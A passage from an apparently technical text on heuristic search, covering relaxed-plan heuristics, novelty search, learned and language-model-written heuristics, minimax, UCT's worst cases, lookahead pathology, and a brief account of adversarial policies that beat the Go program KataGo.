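The last row uses the method that *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes for the planner FF. This method constructs a plan for the relaxed problem and adds up the costs of the plan's actions.

1. Start with the facts that are true in the current state.
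2. Find every action whose preconditions are among these facts, and add the facts that those actions make true. Repeat until all the goals have appeared.
3. Work backwards. For each goal that isn't true in the current state, choose an action that achieves it, then do the same for that action's preconditions.
4. Count each chosen action once.

In the shared case, step 3 chooses the two final actions and then the preparation that both require, which gives 6. No action undoes another, so the planner never has to reconsider a choice, and the procedure therefore takes polynomial time. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition.

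The estimate can still be too high. Suppose one action achieves both goals at a cost of 4, while two separate actions achieve one goal each at a cost of 3. A planner that chooses the lowest-cost action for each goal estimates 3 + 3 = 6, although the true cost is 4. The relaxed plan may also be impossible to carry out. Geffner describes a three-block problem in which one possible relaxed plan moves block a onto c and c onto a at the same time. That plan still has the correct number of actions, three, and repeatedly moving to a state with a lower estimate solves the problem without wasted steps.

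Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, investigated why such crude reasoning works so well. He analysed 30 standard planning domains using an idealised heuristic, the length of the shortest relaxed plan. In 24 of them, the heuristic recognises every dead end, because the goal is unreachable in the relaxed problem whenever it is unreachable in the real one. In 17 of those 24, every local minimum has an exit within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima. In 12 of the 17, every plateau also has an exit within a fixed number of steps.

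FF's search method benefits from this. It searches breadth-first from the current state until it finds one with a lower estimate, moves there and never goes back. Breadth-first search takes time exponential in its depth, so if such a state is always within, say, three steps, the total work stays polynomial. This holds for the 12 domains under the ideal heuristic. FF's heuristic recognises the same dead ends, and in Hoffmann's experiments it mostly had similar local minima and plateaus. But these results come from benchmarks, many of which have simple structures, so they don't show that a new planning problem will be equally easy.

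### Deceptive objectives

In the cases so far, the estimate was separate from the goal, and a better estimate would have fixed the problem. In evolutionary search and other kinds of trial-and-error optimisation, the program often uses the objective itself as its guide, keeping the candidates that score highest and varying them. An objective is deceptive if the route to a good solution passes through candidates that score worse, so that selecting for the score leads away from the solution. Rewards given to an agent for intermediate steps can be deceptive in the same way.

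Lehman and Stanley (2011) demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots in mazes. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce neural networks that controlled the robots. The usual version of the algorithm scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends come close to the goal, so robots that enter them score well, while robots on the correct route must first move away from the goal.

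Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal when choosing which robots to keep. It scores a robot by the average distance between its finishing position and the nearest finishing positions of other robots, including an archive of past ones. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, finishing there scores almost nothing, and the search moves on to places no robot has reached.

| Selection in the hard maze | Successful runs out of 40 |
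| --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 3 |
| Random | 4 |
| Novelty | 39 |

Selecting for the objective did no better than selecting at random. In the easier maze, objective-based selection and novelty search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

Novelty search worked partly because the walls limited where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering off into open space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search guided by the objective. Novelty is also a form of guidance, and the designer has to choose well what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared finishing positions, which have just two dimensions and are closely related to the task. Comparing entire paths would have allowed vastly more ways to be new,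 most of them useless.

### Ways out of a local minimum

Planners usually keep the estimate and add some exploration. The simplest method is to occasionally expand a random open state, but if most open states lie in the same local minimum, the random choice usually will too. Xie, Müller and colleagues (2014), in *Type-Based Exploration with Multiple Search Queues for Satisficing Planning*, group the open states by their values of g and h. For every second expansion, the planner picks a group at random and then a state within it, so a small group is as likely to be picked as a large one. This method solved almost 200 more competition problems than plain greedy search.

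A search can also use several queues to combine different sources of guidance. A relaxed plan indicates which actions are worth trying first, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that alternates between a queue of states reached by those actions and an ordinary queue. Without this guidance, the planner searches a plateau breadth-first, taking states in the order it found them. The suggested actions leave far fewer branches to explore.

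How a planner searches a plateau can determine whether it solves a problem. The planner in *Marvin* (2011) uses FF's method, but replaces breadth-first search on plateaus with a search that expands the least bad state first. In a domain based on the dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that block one another, this raised the number of problems solved from 14 to all 48. In two other cases, breadth-first search gave better results because it failed sooner, so the planner switched earlier to a full best-first search.

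Novelty is also useful in planning. In *Best-First Width Search* (2017), Lipovetzky and Geffner measure a state's novelty by the size of the smallest set of facts that are all true together for the first time in the search. A state that makes a single fact true for the first time has novelty 1, and one that only adds a new pair of facts has novelty 2. Their planners expand the most novel states first and use goal-directed estimates to break ties. They also compare a state only with earlier states that have the same estimates, so a state that makes progress counts as new even if its facts have appeared before. This keeps the search directed toward the goal, unlike the robots' search in the open maze.

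More recent methods try to adjust how much they explore as the search proceeds. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) treats the choice between branches as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best. Standard bandit rules assume rewards within a known range, which heuristic estimates don't have, so the method uses the spread of the estimates under each branch to set how much to explore that branch. It found more plans than greedy best-first search, with fewer node expansions.

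Greedy search stores every state it generates, so a large plateau can exhaust the computer's memory before the search gets past it. Exploration doesn't solve this problem. The method in *GONDOR to the Rescue* limits the memory that greedy search uses and saves selected states as outposts from which the search can resume. Ruml, surveying the field in 2024, still called robust greedy search "a wide open area".

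## Heuristics learned from data or written by language models

Most of the heuristics discussed so far came from people who understood the problem, or from a relaxed version of it. A program can also learn a heuristic by fitting a neural network to examples, and language models can now write heuristics as code. Both kinds often guide search better than standard heuristics, but neither is admissible unless someone takes extra steps to make it so.

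### Errors in both directions

The usual way to fit a network is to minimise the mean squared difference between its estimates and the target costs. Suppose the network can't distinguish two equally common kinds of state, one 10 moves from the goal and the other 14. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is 12, which is 2 too high for the first kind and 2 too low for the second. More generally, a network whose errors average zero must overestimate for some states unless it is exact for all of them.

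If the network's estimate for a state is too low, expanding that state reveals the error, so low estimates mostly slow the search. Estimates that are too high on the best path can make A* return a worse solution, as in the four-state graph above.

### DeepCubeA

*Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, by Agostinelli, McAleer and Shmakov, describes DeepCubeA, a 2019 system that uses the best-known learned heuristic of this kind. DeepCubeA learns without any solved examples.

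1. Scramble a solved cube with between 1 and 30 random moves.
2. For each of the 12 possible quarter turns, take the network's current estimate for the resulting state and add 1. The lowest of these sums is the training target, except that the solved cube always counts as zero.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

Estimates become accurate near the goal first and then further out. The targets come from a frozen copy of the network, which the program replaces only when the training error falls below 0.05. (Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates biases the target downwards, the counterpart of overestimated values in reinforcement learning.)

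The network takes 324 inputs, which encode the colour of each of the 54 stickers. It has two layers of 5,000 and 1,000 units, four blocks of two further layers each, and a single output. Training took 36 hours and used 10 billion scrambled cubes.

The search then orders states by 0.6·g + h, which gives the same order as weighted A* with a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The search expands the 10,000 best states at a time so that graphics processors can evaluate their successors in parallel.

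DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them, a solution two moves too long for 36.4%, and one four moves too long for the rest. The table compares DeepCubeA with optimal solvers that use pattern databases.

| Puzzle | Solved optimally | Average length | Shortest possible | DeepCubeA's time | Optimal solver's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubik's Cube | 60.3% | 21.50 | 20.67 | 24 s | 2.2 s |
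| Three hardest known cubes | 100% | 26 | 26 | 19 s | 13,561 s |
| 15-puzzle | 99.4% | 52.03 | 52.02 | 10 s | 0.002 s |
| 17 hardest 15-puzzles | 17.6% | 82.82 | 80 | 69 s | 1 s |
| 24-puzzle | 97.0% | 89.49 | 89.41 | 19 s | 4,240 s |

The optimal solver was faster on ordinary cubes, but it relies on group theory and 182 GB of tables, while the network takes up 0.06 GB. The learned heuristic's advantage is clearest on the 24-puzzle, where an optimal search can take days.

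Agostinelli and colleagues also measured the network's errors on 100,000 cubes. It overestimated on 33.2% of them, but by more than one move on only 2.6%. Errors this small may not explain why 40% of the solutions were too long. Every quarter turn is an odd permutation of the corners, so the solutions to a given cube all have odd length or all have even length, and any solution longer than the shortest is at least two moves longer. Plain A* would therefore still return a shortest solution if the overestimates along one shortest path were all below 2.

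The weight is a more likely cause. With a weight of 1.67, even a perfect estimate of 15 moves counts as 25. Agostinelli and colleagues chose this weight because it gave the shortest solutions among the settings that fitted in 64 GB of memory. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* reports a smaller experiment that supports this explanation. An ordinary regression network for the 2 × 2 cube gave solutions 0.03% too long with A* and 2.1% too long with a weight of 1.5.

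More accurate predictions don't always guide search better. When Agostinelli and colleagues trained the same network on exact distances computed by an optimal solver, it was more accurate on heavily scrambled cubes, but greedy search with it did worse on cubes scrambled fewer than 20 times. They suspect that the network overestimated the distances for those cubes.

Some later work has made DeepCubeA's approach faster or more general, without making the heuristic admissible. DeepCubeA has to run its network on every successor of every state it expands, which is slow when there are many possible moves. *A\* Search Without Expansions* (Agostinelli, Shmakov and McAleer, 2021) trains a network that estimates the cost through every successor in one pass. In a test on a version of the cube with 1,872 additional moves, each a combination of simpler ones, the number of moves rose 157-fold but the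 computing time rose less than fourfold. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) presents a package that offers learned heuristics and search for pathfinding problems in general.

### Training estimates to stay low

One way to reduce overestimates is to penalise them more than underestimates during training. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* multiplies the squared error by 100 whenever the network's estimate is above the target. For the two kinds of state that are 10 and 14 moves from the goal, the best single estimate drops from 12 to about 10.04. That is still slightly too high for the nearer kind, and no finite penalty would bring it down to 10.

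The method also subtracts 0.1 from every training target. If the estimates start below the true costs and the updates are exact, the estimates stay below. A real network can still overestimate, because it starts with random weights and learns only approximately. The subtraction also means that each move adds only 0.9 to the estimate, so a state 10 moves from the goal would end up with an estimate of 9 unless another heuristic raised it.

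The last step is to subtract a margin from every estimate. To set the margin, the program scrambles the puzzle 10,000 times and finds the largest amount by which the network's estimate exceeds the number of scrambling moves. This margin can be too small, although the paper calls it conservative. Scrambling moves can cancel out, so a state scrambled with 10 moves may be only 4 moves from the goal. If the network estimates 7 for that state, it overestimates by 3, but the program doesn't count this as an overestimate because 7 is less than 10.

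On the 8-puzzle, the penalty and lower targets together removed overestimates on 98.0% of states, and the margin removed the remaining observed overestimates. The method was also tested against ordinary regression.

| Heuristic | 8-puzzle: states without overestimates | 8-puzzle: expansions | 2 × 2 cube: solved within 1,000 expansions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard admissible heuristic | 100% | 17.5 | 2% |
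| Ordinary regression | 66% | 11.7 | 74% |
| Penalty, lower targets and margin | 100% | 13.8 | 58% |

The standard heuristic is Manhattan distance for the 8-puzzle and zero for the cube. Every 8-puzzle solution was optimal, including those found with the regression network, which overestimated on a third of the states. Removing the overestimates made the search slower without improving any solution in this test. For the cube, the paper's reported 100% admissibility relies partly on scramble depth, so it has the same flaw as the margin. The 2 × 2 cube has 3.7 million states, few enough for breadth-first search to compute exact distances.

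The learned estimate doesn't have to be admissible as long as a separate admissible heuristic supplies the lower bound. Explicit estimation search works this way, and the network, or corrections learned during the search, only provides guidance.

### Learning a table that can be checked

Futuhi and Sturtevant avoid the problem of unknown distances by training on pattern databases. A database for the Rubik's Cube might track only the eight corners, which have 88 million arrangements, and store the exact distance for each. The table is admissible for the full cube, so a network whose estimates never exceed the table's is also admissible, and a program can check this for every entry.

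They state the task as a constrained optimisation problem. The average estimate should be as high as possible, no estimate may exceed the true distance, and the network should be small. To approach this, they have the network assign a probability p_k to each possible distance k. For a state with true distance d, their loss is

−log Σ_{k=1}^{d} (k/d)^β p_k − η log p_d.

The sum gives credit for probability placed at or below d, with less credit further below d and none above it. Increasing β favours higher estimates over admissibility. The last term, with a small η, rewards probability on the correct distance.

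Suppose the true distance is 8 and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 is on 7 and β = 1, the first term is −log(0.6 + 0.4 × 7/8), or about 0.05. If the remaining 0.4 is on 9, it is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, gives 0.51 in both cases.

The table compares the two losses with an admissible compressed database of about the same size.

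| Pieces tracked | Average in full table | New loss: average | New loss: share too high | Cross-entropy: share too high | Compressed table: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76 | 0.00003% | 0.2% | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 7.45 | 0.002% | 1.4% | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.92 | 0.009% | 9% | 6.68 |

With the corner network, search generated fewer than half as many states as with the compressed corner table. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe this network as fully admissible, but the rate in the table corresponds to about 26 entries that are too high. For the seven-edge network, the rate corresponds to about 10,000 entries out of 511 million. Some of these errors may be harmless, since a value above the table's can still be below the true distance for the whole cube. They would also be easy to remove, because a program that has checked every entry could store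 the correct values for the exceptions, making the combined heuristic admissible.

Most problems have no such table, so Futuhi and Sturtevant also ask how many training problems are enough. For each problem, they take the largest overestimate along an optimal path, which limits how much A* can lose. They then bound how far the average of this quantity over all problems can exceed its average over N training problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the difference is at most proportional to

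H √((n + log(1/δ)) / N),

where n is the number of states, H is the largest possible overestimate and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The 1/√N means that halving the difference takes four times as many problems. The n means that N has to be larger than the number of states before the bound becomes useful, which is hopeless for the full Rubik's Cube.

They get better results by restricting what the heuristic can be. Their analysis uses the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexibly a family of heuristics can fit arbitrary results on a set of problems. A more flexible family needs more training data. When all edges cost the same, the pseudo-dimension for general measures of A*'s performance is at most of order n log n. Learning a pattern database with m entries reduces this to m log n, and for neural networks they derive a bound that depends mainly on the number of layers and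 weights. In an experiment with the corner database, the difference between training and overall error shrank at about the predicted rate. However, these guarantees cover averages over problems drawn from the same source, so they don't guarantee that any particular solution is optimal.

### Language models that write heuristics

A language model can write a heuristic as a short program, which people can read and a planner can run without calling the model again. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model the rules of a planning domain, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for two other domains. They told the model that the heuristic did not need to be admissible. They asked for 25 programs per domain, ran greedy best-first search with each one on training tasks, and kept the program that solved the most tasks.

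They tested the chosen programs on 720 tasks from eight domains, many of them far larger than the training tasks. The largest Blocksworld task, in which a robot restacks blocks, had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. Heuristics written by the model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 tasks, while FF's relaxed-plan heuristic solved 243 in the same Python planner. The additive heuristic, the best standard heuristic in a much faster C++ planner, solved 324. All 200 of DeepSeek R1's programs cost about $6 in total.

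The chosen Blocksworld program shows how much such a heuristic can overestimate. For each misplaced block, it adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it, so a tower of 10 misplaced blocks gets an estimate of 100. Yet a robot can always solve such a task in at most 40 actions by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers. The estimate is still useful for greedy search, which uses only the order in which the heuristic ranks states, because it falls as the robot clears the blocks on top.

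Corrêa and colleagues compared plan lengths only with those that FF's heuristic produced. The lengths were mostly similar, but DeepSeek R1's heuristic gave consistently shorter plans in Blocksworld and longer ones for large tasks in Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors. Its Miconic plans had up to 1,500 steps, while FF's never exceeded 800, although FF also solved fewer of those tasks. The comparison didn't include optimal plan lengths, so it doesn't show how much longer than optimal either heuristic's plans were.

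*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) requests a new heuristic from a language model for every task. According to Corrêa and colleagues, this approach outperformed the standard heuristics but needed fewer expansions on only one task, which suggests that its advantage was speed. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) tests whether a planner can follow the estimates straight to the goal. When it can't, the language model receives the counterexample and repairs the program. This method took about 7.4 times fewer model calls than the previous best method and solved more of the large test tasks. However, a plan found without backtracking isn't necessarily short.

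In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) look for one heuristic that works in every domain. Language models repeatedly rewrite C++ programs, and the system keeps programs that differ in speed and in how well they guide the search. The additive heuristic, the strongest of 19 standard heuristics, solved 352 of 720 test tasks, and the best evolved program solved 368. It takes FF's estimate, which may already be too high, and adds penalties for unachieved goals and for actions that change the same variable.

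The difference of 16 tasks is small, and Gestrin and Seipp selected this program by its test results. Their selection score during training rewards solved tasks and short running times but doesn't include plan cost, and their main results don't report plan cost either. They note that the heuristics are unsuitable for optimal planning.

### Generated heuristics with a guarantee

A language model can also choose the simplified problem and leave the estimates to the planner. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write a program that selects which facts each pattern database tracks. The planner computes exact distances in those databases and divides each action's cost among them. An action of cost 1 might count as 0.5 in each of two databases, so the sum of their estimates never counts it as more than 1. The heuristic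 is admissible whatever the model selects, and a bad choice only makes the search slower. The generated programs matched or beat the best standard method in four of seven domains.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a system of the same name that allows any heuristic that comes with a proof that it is consistent, and therefore admissible. A language model writes the heuristic and a proof in Lean, a programming language whose proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The proof covers every task in the domain that meets certain stated assumptions, which the planner checks before it searches.

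For Miconic, the model's heuristic is

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (other floors the lift must visit).

If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which is exact. A lift movement reaches at most one required floor, and boarding or leaving reduces the passenger count by 1. No action therefore lowers the estimate by more than 1, and the estimate is zero at the goal, so the heuristic is consistent.

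GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted heuristic and proof for all 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried, averaging $17 and 70 minutes per domain. With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks optimally, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, where a worker who walks past a needed spanner can't go back for it, and the heuristic detects such dead ends.

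Corrêa and colleagues also used eight of these domains in their experiments, with 90 test tasks in each. The table compares the results.

| Domain | Greedy, additive heuristic | Greedy, DeepSeek R1's heuristic | Optimal, Scorpion | Optimal, LeanPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 44 | 66 | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 29 | 22 | 9 | 16 |
| Floortile | 14 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 40 | 37 |
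| Rovers | 33 | 32 | 17 | 18 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 30 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 51 | 59 | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 324 | 373 | 175 | 227 |

The greedy searches had 30 minutes per task and the optimal ones had five, so the totals overstate how much harder it is to find optimal plans. The difference also varies a lot between domains. It is large in Blocksworld, Miconic and Transport, where finding some plan is easy, but in Sokoban and Spanner the optimal planners do about as well as the greedy ones. In Floortile the optimal planners do better, even with less time.

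LeanPlan currently handles only problems in which every action costs 1. Its assumptions can also be too narrow. In one new domain, about moving water between tanks, the check rejected three test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved.

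## Evaluation errors in game trees and Monte Carlo tree search

All the searches described so far continue until they reach a goal. In chess or Go, the end of the game is usually too many moves away for that. The program instead looks a limited distance ahead and gives each position there a heuristic value, called the leaf evaluation, in place of searching the rest of the game. (A later section shows when this amounts to adding a heuristic to the reward.) The program then makes a move and searches again from the next position. Agents that must act before they have a complete plan, such as a robot in unfamiliar terrain, work the same way.

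Admissibility does not guarantee a good result for such an agent. The agent adds the cost of the steps it looks ahead to the estimate at the state where it stops. Suppose it can go to A or B at a cost of 1 each, and the cheapest route to the goal costs 6 through A and 9 through B.

| Lookahead | Through A | Through B | Agent moves to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | A |
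| 2 steps | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | B |

All four estimates are admissible and consistent. A* would still find the route of cost 6, because it can return to the branch through A when the scores beyond B rise. The agent has already moved to B by then, and in a game it can't take the move back.

### Minimax

Minimax is the standard way to use leaf evaluations in a two-player game. One player, Max, wants a high value, and the other, Min, wants a low one. The program works backwards from the leaves, giving each position the highest value among its successors if Max is to move and the lowest if Min is.

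Suppose Max has two moves. Min's replies to the first lead to leaves worth 0.5 and 0.6, and the replies to the second lead to leaves worth 0.2 and 0.9. The moves are worth 0.5 and 0.2, so Max should play the first. If the evaluation scores the 0.2 leaf as 0.7, the second move appears to be worth 0.7 and Max plays it. Min then replies with the move that is really worth 0.2 to Max. An error at the 0.9 leaf alone would not change Max's choice, because the second move would still be worth at most 0.2.

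Overestimates and underestimates can both mislead the search in a game tree, because a value that is too high for Max is too low for Min, and the program has to predict the moves of both players.

### UCT step by step

Minimax searches every line to the same depth, except those it can prove irrelevant. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers also apply to text, looks further along promising lines. Its most widely used form is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. UCT starts with the current position and repeats three steps.

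1. **Selection.** Go down the tree from the current position. At each position s, choose the move a with the highest

   Q(s, a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) ),

   where Q(s, a) is the average result of the move so far, n(s) is the number of visits to s, and n(s, a) is the number of times the search has chosen a there. Untried moves come first. At Min's positions, subtract the second term and choose the lowest score.
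2. **Evaluation.** On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it and give it a value R. The original method plays random moves to the end of the game and uses the result. Other versions use a hand-written heuristic or a neural network.
3. **Averaging.** For every move on the path, increase n(s, a) by 1 and then add (R − Q(s, a)) / n(s, a) to Q(s, a).

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average. A move's second term in the selection formula grows while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually returns to every move. With unlimited time, the averages converge to the minimax values.

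The wait can be long if a good move gets a low first evaluation. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and c = 0.2. Move A is worth 0.9, but its first leaf evaluation is 0.1. Every later evaluation in A's subtree is correct. Move B is worth 0.6, and all its evaluations are correct.

| Visits so far | Visits to A | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | B |
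| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 | B |
| 500 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | B |

The search does not visit A again until visit 822, which returns 0.9 and raises A's average to 0.5. The next visit to A raises the average to 0.63. If the search stops after 822 visits or fewer, the program plays the wrong move.

The delay depends heavily on c. A gets its second visit on visit 18 with c = 0.4, but only after about 70 billion visits with c = 0.1. A long delay lasts roughly e^((gap/c)²) visits, where the gap is the difference between the two averages, here 0.5.

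An error in the other direction does much less harm. If A's evaluations were correct and B's first value were 1 instead of 0.6, the search would visit B again, get 0.6, and switch to A. As in A*, the search soon corrects an evaluation that makes a state look too good, but it may never return to a state that looked too bad.

Averaging also slows recovery further up the tree. If the position in the example lies inside a larger tree, the level above uses its average result, which is still about 0.6 after 821 visits. After n visits with an average of v, raising the average to τ takes n(τ − v)/(r − τ) more visits if each returns r. Here it takes about 1,640 more visits to reach 0.8. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) derive this formula for r = 1 and conclude that recovering from poor early choices can take very many visits. They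 add that simply replacing the average with minimax tends to be brittle.

### The worst case for UCT

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, show how such delays multiply. In their tree of depth D, the best path ends in a reward of 1. Leaving it at the first step gives (D − 1)/D, at the second (D − 2)/D, and so on down to zero. Because the reward for leaving shrinks with each step, staying on the best path looks like a mistake at every level until the search reaches the end.

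If the search has to go down the right branch m times at one level, the level above needs at least about e^(m/(2D²)) visits. Applying this at each level gives a tower of exponentials. The proof starts from m = 2, where this bound is barely above 1, so it also uses the fact that the number of visits at least doubles from each level to the one above. This happens because the right branch has the lower average until the search finds the reward of 1, so UCT chooses it only after visiting the other branch more often. In a tree 20 levels deep, doubling brings the number of visits past 8,000, after which the exponential bound is larger than the doubling bound. Four levels below the root, the number of visits already has hundreds of billions of digits, and each remaining level applies the exponential again.

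This happens because UCT's selection score isn't a true upper bound on a move's value. The formula was derived for samples from a fixed distribution, but the results below a move change as the search changes its choices there. Coquelin and Munos prove a much better worst-case bound for a version that explores far more near the root, but even on easy trees, this version samples almost uniformly there for a time exponential in the depth.

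### Shallow traps in chess

Real games contain milder versions of this problem. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a position, reached by a bad move, from which the opponent can force a win within k levels. A minimax search of depth k + 1 always finds it. In a sample of positions from 200 grandmaster chess games, about 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves, counting both players' moves, had a trap at level 5 or below. Such traps are unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board rather than on the capture of one piece.

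They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed, with c = 0.4, the value that worked best. Each row below is one chess position. The correct value of the trap move is −1, a certain loss.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In level-5 and level-7 traps, UCT barely distinguishes a losing move from the best one. It did not reliably do better even when the search started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its iterations on positions deeper than the forced win.

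A better leaf evaluation did not fix this. Ramanujan and colleagues made UCT much stronger by replacing random playouts with the evaluation from the program GNU Chess, but with 50,000 iterations it only matched a two-level minimax search using the same evaluation. They also found that 52% of 50 grandmaster games contained at least one "soft trap", where a bad move loses a significant advantage rather than the game.

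These tests used random playouts and a hand-written evaluation. Neural networks have since made tree search competitive in chess. Leela Chess Zero, which combines the two, won a cup in the Top Chess Engine Championship (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Deeper search usually improves play, and the chess computer Deep Blue succeeded largely because faster hardware let it search deeper. But around 1980, Beal and Nau found artificial games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions. Nau (1983) calls such game trees pathological and reports that they form a large class.

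In these games, each final position is randomly a win or a loss, independent of its neighbours. Suppose every position has two moves, and the odds are set so that the player to move is losing in the same share of positions at every level, which works out to 38%. The evaluation misjudges a small fraction e of positions at every depth. Looking one move ahead changes the error rate as follows.

- In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The position looks won if the evaluation misjudges either of them, which has a probability of about 2e.
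- In a won position with only one winning move, the position looks lost if the evaluation misjudges the result of that move, which has a probability of about e.
- In a won position with two winning moves, the evaluation has to misjudge both, which has a probability of only e².

If q is the share of won positions with only one winning move, every two levels of search multiply the error rate by about 2q. In this game q is 76%, so the error rate grows by about half every two levels. If the evaluation is wrong 1% of the time at the leaves, the value ten levels up is wrong more than 7% of the time.

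The same calculation suggests why deeper search doesn't increase errors in most real games. Neighbouring positions tend to be alike, so a player who is winning often has several winning moves. If q is below one half, errors shrink as the search gets deeper. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes this dependence between nearby positions as the most common explanation.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle. They found that looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations in all three games, and concluded that this is more common than people had thought. The effect was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and evaluations that take only a few distinct values.

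Pathology also occurs without an opponent. In the choice between A and B at the start of this section, looking one step ahead gives the right move, but looking two steps ahead gives the wrong one. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) showed that deeper lookahead can hurt even when the heuristic is admissible and consistent. Later findings differ on what prevents pathology. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) found that consistency helped most and admissibility helped only in some cases, while *Thinking Too Much* cites a study of the 8-puzzle in which pessimistic heuristics, the opposite of admissible ones, prevented pathology. *Thinking Too Much* also describes pathology as a practical problem in pathfinding.

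### Pathology in UCT

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether UCT has the same problem. They built artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. With two moves per position, γ is the same as q above.

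They prove that when γ = 1, UCT with a budget of N positions is pathological if

c ≥ √( N³ / (2 ln N) ),

even if every leaf evaluation is exactly right. With such a large c, the exploration term outweighs any difference in the averages, so UCT fills the tree level by level. Suppose Max is winning, with one winning move and one losing move. One level below those moves, 100% of the positions after the winning move are wins for Max, compared with 50% after the losing move. At the next level the shares are 50% and 25%, and then 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves at each level, and most positions in the tree are near the bottom. The averages for the two moves therefore become almost equal, and which positions UCT has visited on the unfinished bottom level can decide between them.

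This condition requires c to be at least about 330 for N = 100 and at least about 233,000 for N = 10,000, compared with the 0.4 that worked best in chess. The theorem therefore does not cover UCT with an ordinary constant.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested smaller values of c, often far below the theorem's threshold. For each setting, they generated 500 games of depth 50 and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They drew leaf evaluations from the distribution of values that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions, so that the evaluations had realistic errors. With γ = 1, accuracy fell as the search grew for all five values of c they tested. With γ = 0.9, the decline occurred mainly with many moves per position and larger values of c, and with γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax was also pathological, particularly for γ of 0.7 or more. They also reported pathology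 in UCT with exact evaluations where exploration was high.

To compare the model with chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate γ for individual positions, and found it was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of them. The artificial games have the same γ everywhere, but in chess it varies and is close to zero in many positions. They leave open whether UCT becomes pathological in any real game, and recommend plotting its performance against search effort before relying on it.

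### Attacks on Go programs

The evaluation errors in these models are random. But a neural network can make the same mistake in every position of a certain kind, in which case more search may only repeat the mistake.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that learned through self-play to estimate the probability of winning and suggest moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo, using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker loses to human amateurs.

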